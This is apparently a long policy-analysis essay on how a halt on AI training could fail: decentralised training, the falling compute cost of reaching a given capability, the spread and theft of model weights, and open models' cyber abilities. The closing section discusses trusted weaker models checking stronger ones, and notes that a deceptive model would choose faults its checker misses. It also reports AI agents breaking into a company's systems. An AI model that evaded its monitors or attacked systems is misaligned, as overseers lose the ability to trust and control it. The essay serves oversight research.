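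By mid-2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with around 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. A common rule of thumb is that training compute, in FLOP, equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text). Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 8,000 times less than the largest run in Epoch AI's September 2025 estimates. The draft treaty would still require approval for such a run, because its threshold is 10^22 FLOP.

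These models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Optimists can answer that the projects aimed to show that such training was possible, not to produce the best model, and that the methods were improving quickly. Volunteers have also pooled a lot of hardware before. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, though they would be much less useful for training AI.

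Sceptics point out that the new methods reduce communication but not the total amount of computing, so the largest companies keep their advantage. Those companies can also adopt any improvement a start-up discovers. Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead for these reasons, but say it is uncertain how closely others could follow. That depends largely on whether the savings in communication extend to methods that split a very large model across sites, which they leave open. So far, the savings have been shown only when each site holds a complete copy of the model.

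A decentralised project could break a halt even if it were years behind the leading companies, provided that a dangerous model by then needed much less compute than it does today. Kryś and colleagues also think the later stages of training, which can add a lot of ability to an existing model, are well suited to scattered chips. An analyst who believes decentralised training will stay small can concentrate on the largest hidden cluster, but one who expects it to grow has to count every unmonitored chip, including those in clusters that the draft treaty would leave alone.

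## How fast is the cost of reaching a given capability falling?

The number of hidden chips it would take to defeat a halt depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. That amount falls as researchers find better methods and data, even though the newest models cost more to train than any before them.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives examples of the falling cost of reaching a given capability. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Training OpenAI's more advanced GPT-4 in 2023 reportedly cost up to $100 million, a rise of nearly threefold a year from GPT-3.

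Frontier cost is what a developer pays to train the most capable model so far, and catch-up cost is what a later developer pays to reach the same capability. Frontier cost rises because developers keep using more compute. Ansari cites an estimate that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or quadruples every year, while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two years between 2006 and 2021. At those rates, spending on frontier training has to rise about 2.8-fold a year.

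As the cost of building frontier models rises, fewer companies can afford to stay near the leader, which makes a pause among developers easier to arrange. But the pause becomes shorter as the cost of catching up falls, because outsiders need less money to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. Cheaper catch-up also weakens a verified halt and gives defenders less time before a new capability spreads.

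### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Money buys a number of operations, and a training method turns those operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the number of operations a given sum buys, and f_a is the performance the best available method gets from those operations. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone gets better performance from the same budget. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which had applied them to training data.

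Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, while a leading company keeps training with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a small firm with 10^24. After 5.7 years, the small firm can match the leader's present model. By then, the leader can train a model that would take 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP using today's methods. The leader will therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

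Being ahead protects people only if a defence exists, and even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed. The lead can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and further spending improved accuracy very little.

A pause removes the performance effect for the developers who join it, while outsiders still benefit from the access effect. How quickly outsiders catch up depends partly on what they can learn about the leaders' methods. OpenAI published details of the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

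### Three estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Researchers infer how fast methods are improving from models whose training compute, release date and performance they know. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. Loss falls when a model has more parameters (N) or more training data (D), and they assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying both by a constant factor each year:

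loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

In this formula, t is time in years, g and h are the yearly gains from better methods, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the amount needed for a fixed loss falls at the combined rate g + h. In the best fit, this amount halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction per year, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time.

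This estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't cleanly separate the effects of compute and methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the total gain over the period by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain to roughly twofold.

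Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to score models, then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models within a family share methods and differ mainly in size. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

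The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from twelve models. Because k is in the exponent, halving it would square the answer, changing a sixfold yearly fall to about 34-fold. The central estimates are fourfold and fivefold for the two older Llama families and about twentyfold for the newest. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a full range of a factor of 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures catch-up more directly. Scher set capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index and tracked the least compute that anyone had used to reach each one between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold a year for the median level, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most.

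One check on these figures is to compare two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, using about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall about 40-fold in a year.

However, the rates for the individual capability levels behind the average range from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated one-tenth of the compute, but training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. The method also selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level, so underestimates are likely to affect the trend.

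A critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and were easier to catch up with than models from OpenAI or Google. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold fall at one capability level, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

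Earlier work on image recognition shows that the apparent contribution of better methods can depend heavily on the capability level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models could reach an easy target by using more compute, so better methods appear to contribute little. Those models might have needed impossible amounts of compute to reach a hard target, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

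The three estimates therefore measure different things. The lowest leaves out everything after pre-training, the middle one excludes models known to have learned from stronger ones, and the highest includes those models because learning from a stronger model is one way to catch up. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the first two studies, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

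### Do small projects gain as much as large ones?

All three estimates assume that progress comes with time and helps everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether progress also depends on how much compute a developer uses. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each innovation saved.

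Most of the changes tested saved less than half the compute, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The exception was the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Nearly all current language models use it. Its advantage grew with scale. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

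Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, when a typical notable model used about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a project with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

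If they are right, a hidden project on a few chips gains much less from new methods than the published rates imply. A halt might also slow the progress that threatens it, because developers who could not train larger models would get less out of methods that work best at scale and find it harder to discover new ones. This would help the halt, but it offers little protection at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is far above the scale at which they estimate gains in the thousands.

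The evidence is also thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of better training data. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data probably explains this more easily than scale does. A ceiling on compute would not stop people from improving their data.

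### When will the treaty's ceiling be too high?

The largest training run in Epoch AI's September 2025 estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit in the draft treaty. If the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of r each year, a project within the limit could reach it after ln(500) / ln(r) years, according to the closure-time formula.

The last column of the table shows how long the cost in dollars would take to fall by the same factor of 500, assuming that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years. That doubling multiplies the yearly fall by about 1.41, so a sixfold yearly fall in compute becomes an 8.5-fold yearly fall in cost.

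| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until cost falls 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 6× (frontier models) | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 16× (catch-up, median) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60× (catch-up, weighted average) | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Counting from September 2025, the ceiling would become too high for this capability between early 2027 and mid-2031. Epoch AI's even wider interval of 2 to 50 gives a range of 1.6 to nine years.

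Cheaper hardware lets more organisations afford the operations a model needs, but it does not change the number of operations, so it does not affect the treaty's ceiling. A run that costs $500 million today is beyond most organisations, but thousands could pay for it at $1 million. The hardware trend is also the older of the two, with data ending in 2021, and strong demand for chips could keep prices up for years.

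A government that needs two years' notice would decide differently depending on which rate in the table is correct. If the cost falls threefold or sixfold a year, it has time to wait for better evidence. At 16-fold it has less than three months to spare, and at 60-fold it is already six months late. Secure counters inside chips, which would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, would arrive too late at almost any of these rates.

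The government could also lower the ceiling as methods improve. To keep a 500-fold margin while the requirement falls sixfold a year, it would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate. The ceiling would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over two and a half years, and sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

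### Which assumptions matter most?

The calculation assumes a constant rate. If a sixfold yearly fall slowed to threefold after one year, because a halt cut off large experiments, closure time would be 5.0 years instead of 3.5. If it instead sped up to 16-fold at that point, because AI systems took over much of the research, closure time would be 2.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress comes in occasional large steps, such as the Transformer, with long periods of small refinements between them. If so, a smooth curve could be badly wrong over the next two years even if it is roughly right over ten.

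The 5 × 10^26 figure is also the size of a large recent run, not a known danger level. If a dangerous model would take ten times as much compute with today's methods, closure time is 2.1 years longer if the compute needed falls threefold a year, but only about seven months longer if it falls 60-fold a year. If the model would take a tenth as much, closure time is shorter by the same amounts.

The choice of rate should also depend on the fallback. If a halt begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model, a secret project has no such model to learn from and must develop the capability by itself. The slower estimates, which concern the frontier or leave out models that learned from stronger ones, are a better guide to how long that would take. In a developers' pause, outsiders are trying to match models that already exist and that they may be able to use, so the catch-up estimates of 16-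 to 60-fold are more suitable. Those estimates are also suitable for judging how long defenders have after a new capability first appears.

The distinction is imperfect, since a secret project could still use existing models to write training data or help with research. But a government that applied the 60-fold rate to a halt might give up on it too soon, and developers who applied the threefold rate to a pause might expect it to last much longer than it could.

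### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make catching up much cheaper. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is still above the treaty's ceiling, but with a sixfold reduction each year, it would fall below the ceiling in about a year and a half instead of three and a half. The ratio may not hold for models so much larger and more general than BERT.

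Analysts usually count only the student's compute and leave out the teacher's, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. The student-only figure is the right one if the teacher already exists and the student's developer can use it. It is misleading for an attempt to go beyond every existing model, because distillation lets a developer reach a known level of capability with less compute but does not by itself advance the frontier.

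Developers can make distillation harder by restricting who uses their models. Scher mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Open-weight models have no such protection, so a secret project could keep using them as teachers throughout a halt.

### More training after pre-training, and more computing per answer

After pre-training, developers improve a model with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They produce reasoning models this way. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute.

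Few developers publish how much compute this later training uses. Scher believes it was less than a tenth of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models he studied, though some, such as Grok 4, used a lot more. As the share grows, an estimate that leaves it out will understate the compute needed to train new models. An inspector has to count it too, because a project could keep its pre-training below the ceiling and do the rest of the training afterwards.

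Reasoning models also move part of the cost from training to use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the European threshold and similar rules and finds that none sets requirements for the compute used to run a model. A developer could therefore train a smaller model and improve its performance by letting it reason for longer, try each problem many times or use other software.

How far this weakens a limit on training depends on what it costs to run the model. Scher argues that running costs are generally too small to matter for catastrophic misuse, and cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic agrees that such sums would not stop an attacker, but says models are still far from catastrophic capabilities, so it is more useful to look at the jobs people now pay to have models do, where cost does matter. Both could be right about different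 fallbacks. At $24 an attack, cost gives defenders little protection, but high running costs could still help a halt by limiting dangerous work to large sites.

### Is it getting cheaper to complete a task?

The price of using AI provides a separate check on these trends. Companies usually charge by the token, and Scher's median figure for the fall in price per token at a given benchmark score is 37-fold a year. But a newer model may use many more tokens to finish the same job. If the price per token halves and the model uses three times as many, the task costs 50 per cent more. The smaller Qwen model from the earlier comparison took a tenth as much compute to train as the older one, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers at about the same price per token.

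Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this in a second study, *The Price of Progress*, in November 2025. Scher reports that they found the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better methods.

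*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training and to Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the price study is about running models, whereas the 2024 estimate is for training them.

It is less clear whether the price per task has continued to fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) multiplied each model's listed price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for quality. The resulting index rose by an estimated 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the index may have fallen.

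At face value, even the bottom of that interval is a slower decline than the fivefold one in the earlier study. But Zhu had token counts only from July and August 2026 and applied them to all the earlier months, so about two-thirds of the observations use token counts measured at a later date. Zhu concludes that the figures cannot be used to test the earlier finding, and they don't show that prices have stopped falling.

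A government now has reasonable evidence that tasks were getting cheaper until late 2025, but little evidence either way since then. Somebody could easily collect better data by running the same tests on each new model when it comes out and recording the tokens used and the price that day.

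## How quickly do model weights spread beyond recall?

Anyone who can download a model's weights gets its capabilities without paying to train it. A leading open model takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. After that, the developer can't ban the user or see what they do with the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

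Recall is therefore impossible for any model whose weights developers have published. The time left for the next dangerous capability depends on the open-weight lag, which most estimates from 2026 put at three to seven months.

Download counts are less useful for judging whether a model can still be recalled, because a single copy outside the developer's control is enough to prevent a recall. They are also a poor measure of how many copies exist, since one user may download the same model many times and people pass on copies that no website records. People also publish modified versions, some of which no longer refuse harmful requests. The counts do give some idea of which models are popular.

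### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so a stocktake won't detect it the way weighing a plutonium stockpile would show that some had been stolen. Deleting the original also doesn't prove that no copies remain.

Barnett notes that tamper-proof records of a training run might not reveal every copy of the weights. Someone could reconstruct the weights from physical traces of the chips' activity, such as their power use, or may have taken a copy before the surveillance began. He concludes that once a dangerous model exists, authorities should at least monitor what its developer runs and keep watching for copies leaving.

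### Four months behind, or seven?

Epoch AI estimates the lag in general ability from ECI scores, and AISI runs its own tests of cyber skills.

| Published | What the researchers compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
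| July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | just under 7 months for the best open model |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI had published no newer estimate by 18 November. Two other results from 2026 are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research had found a lag of 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index.

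For its May estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that model. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times using random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

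This rule is generous: if an open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The average gap was 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. The same data can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, shows how the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. In late May, Kimi K2.6 was therefore still behind a model more than six months old under the strict rule. But the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the two models may have been level.

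AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, and gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this simulation, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

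In AISI's earlier tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. The lag in cyber ability therefore appears to have shortened, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. Epoch AI's October figure for the cyber lag is near the top of AISI's July range, but the two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

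### Why the lag depends on the task

To carry out a long attack, a model must know the individual techniques and keep to a plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long operation.

Epoch AI sees heavier tuning to public benchmarks among open models, which suggests that the general lag is longer than four months in practice. It would be longer still if closed developers are withholding their best models.

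How far an open model lags can differ even between two cyber tests. Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), this beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. On Z.ai's figures, open models had no lag at finding known vulnerabilities but were still behind at exploiting them.

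AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, The Decoder reported. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

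Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. On this test, open models had already caught up for an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, but they were still well behind for attacks that must work reliably. Real networks would be harder than the test network, which has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

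Past lags may also not predict how long open models will take to match the newest capabilities. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before those jumps, but AISI warns that this result does not predict whether later open models will match the jumps themselves.

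An estimate of the lag can still help defenders plan. Suppose a new attack capability appears in a closed model, evaluators take a month to publish their findings, and hospitals need another five months to repair their software. If the lag is seven months, the hospitals finish a month before an open model has the same capability, but if it is four months, they finish two months too late. Current estimates of the lag vary enough to change the hospitals' decision, and a hospital that cannot work faster should start as soon as the capability appears.

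### How soon can an ordinary computer run it?

The danger from a published model also depends on who has the hardware to run it. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. Those 16 GPUs are the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

People who don't own a server can rent one. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. Renting at least gives the cloud company a record of the customer, which running a model at home does not.

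In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model running on one gaming card could match the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The researchers worked out the largest model that would fit:

memory needed = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has about 29.8 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than a gigabyte) of memory. The researchers allowed 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead, which leaves about 21 GiB for the weights. A model of about 40 billion parameters fits in that space if it is compressed to roughly half a byte per parameter.

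They then fitted one trend line to the best models of this size and another to the best models of any size, and measured the gap between the lines in months. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 in Arena's user votes. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so Arena's figure may be closer to the gap a user would notice.

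Longer answers use more memory. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the working memory to about 15 GiB. That would reduce the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compresses the working memory too.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, shows how quickly a capability can go from a closed model to a home computer.

| Date | Model | Months since o1 |
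|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, a closed model | 0 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1, an open model that Epoch AI described as a rival to o1 | 1.5 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek publishes an updated R1, 0.6 ECI points below o1 | 5.7 |
| 29 July 2025 | Alibaba publishes Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which fits on one gaming card and scores 53 to o1's 52 on the Artificial Analysis index | 7.8 |

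If o1 had been dangerous, defenders would have had between six weeks and six months before anyone could download a similar model, and just under eight months before one could run on a gaming graphics card. They could have gained almost three more months by starting in September 2024, when OpenAI released early versions of o1. The Alibaba model was slightly behind o1 on the other three measures that Epoch AI used, so a full match may have taken longer than eight months.

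Newer capabilities may take longer to reach home computers. At AI Engineer's 2026 World's Fair, a speaker named Osman predicted that a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, an estimate he called conservative. It would have to be a new, more efficient model, because GLM-5.2 itself is too large for such a card. If he is right, a government that wanted to contain models this capable would have until about the end of 2027 before gaming computers could run them.

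### Theft can remove the lag altogether

Theft can put a closed model's weights beyond recall before any open model catches up. It can also be harder to notice than publication, because a thief has good reason to hide it. If a rival government stole a frontier model just before a halt, a dangerous model would already be beyond inspectors' reach when the halt began.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, proposes five security levels based on the attackers a developer could probably keep out. The first level covers amateurs, the second covers professionals who make opportunistic attempts with modest resources, and the third covers organised criminals and insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and the fifth covers their highest-priority operations.

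Public evidence about how well developers protect model weights comes largely from the developers themselves. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That statement is too old to use as a current reading, but a useful reading would likewise include the kinds of attacker that a developer does not claim to keep out.

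One defence relies on the size of the weights. If a developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte takes 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 25 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), whom Barnett cites, found that aggressive compression makes theft easier. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

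### Should developers publish their most capable models?

Open weights have benefits that a closed service does not offer. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer, and the developer can't change or discontinue the model the hospital relies on. Safety researchers outside the big companies can study how open models work internally. AISI says some of its research requires access to weights.

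Open models also reduce the power of the few companies with the most compute. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. A company that can switch to an open model is less vulnerable to a closed developer's price increases. This creates a conflict for anyone trying to preserve a fallback, because a government that banned open weights to keep recall possible could leave a handful of companies in control of advanced AI.

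The strongest recent example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

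Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. His position would still allow some models to be open, but someone would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous before the weights are released.

Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser supports his point about speed. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes in its code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to learn what it repairs. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A user would only have to click a link for an attack to work. Defenders may have had months to prepare for the model, but for each new vulnerability they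 have only the time between the published fix and the update.

Attackers are already using open systems. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that open-source AI agents were involved in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But there is little sign yet of widespread harm to individuals. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. These surveys would probably miss attacks on governments and companies, and GLM-5.3 was only weeks old at the time of the September survey.

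If only some researchers need the weights, a developer could share them privately instead of publishing them. That would preserve some of the benefit for safety research but do little for hospitals or small companies. Recall would also depend on every recipient's cooperation.

Developers have begun to offer models as a service for a short time before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI reported in their assessment that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Anyone who wanted to delay publication then had at most four days to persuade Moonshot.

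Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for longer. KrASIA reported in August that the company would delay the public release by about two weeks for further security checks, and would at first limit the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. By mid-October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Two weeks is enough time to run tests, but it is a small part of the months that defenders need. Restrictions on particular functions also become hard to enforce once the weights are public.

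American policy has so far focused on closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk does not yet cover open ones. A review of an open model would have to finish before the developer published the weights, and the leading open developers are Chinese companies that an American framework may not bind.

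## How wide is the gap between trusted models and the models they would check?

A developer that has secured its strongest model's weights may still not know whether to rely on the model's work. One fallback is to have a weaker, trusted model check the stronger model's code, research or advice. This fails once the weaker model can no longer tell good work from bad, so the indicator is the capability gap between the two models.

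*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own AI agents, treats models below a certain capability level as trusted. Phuong and colleagues expect these models to help with oversight while the capability gap between them and the models they check is "small enough". A developer would have to put a number on "small enough" to use the gap as a warning.

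### Four ways to measure it

The ECI is the simplest measure of the gap. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, a trusted model released 18 months before the untrusted one scores 21 points lower, or about 22 at Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 15 points a year. The actual gap can be wider. Claude Fable 5.2 set its record only 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher.

If five ECI points still correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, a 21-point gap means the model being checked can complete tasks about 18 times as long as the trusted model can (2^(21/5)). For example, a trusted model that can complete tasks that take a person one hour would be checking a model that can complete tasks that take a person about 18 hours.

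On head-to-head ratings such as Arena's, a model 400 points ahead of another should win about 91 per cent of votes between them.

The fourth measure is how well the trusted model judges the stronger model's output. Researchers give the trusted model a mixture of sound and faulty work, then average the share of sound work it accepts and the share of faulty work it rejects. This average, called balanced accuracy, is more informative than the overall share of correct verdicts. If 95 per cent of the work is sound, a checker that approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent.

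Only this last measure tests the condition the fallback depends on. It is also the hardest to take, because someone must already know which work is faulty. Researchers therefore use problems with known answers or plant the faults themselves. Anyone can look up the other three measures on the day a model comes out, but they measure how well models do the work, which can be a poor guide to how well models check it.

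Some work is far easier to check than to do. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be beyond a supercomputer, but a pocket calculator can confirm the answer to a smaller version of the problem by multiplying the factors together. A checker 21 points behind would easily manage this kind of task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research on other tasks where models seem to be better at producing work than at checking it.

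A checker's instructions can matter more than its general ability. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found no clear link between nine models' capability and how far they fell short when checking for a simple kind of data leak. Telling the models what to look for removed 61 per cent of the shortfall.

### Better models make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning. The judges caught errors less often when a stronger model had written the answer. Improving the untrusted model therefore makes checking harder, even if the checker stays the same.

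Using a more capable judge did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's ability to solve them. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither added much.

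These were honest mistakes by models that are now old. A model trying to get bad work past its checker would presumably choose faults the checker was likely to miss, so the results may overstate how well checking would work against such a model, which is the case the fallback is meant for.

### Four games of deception

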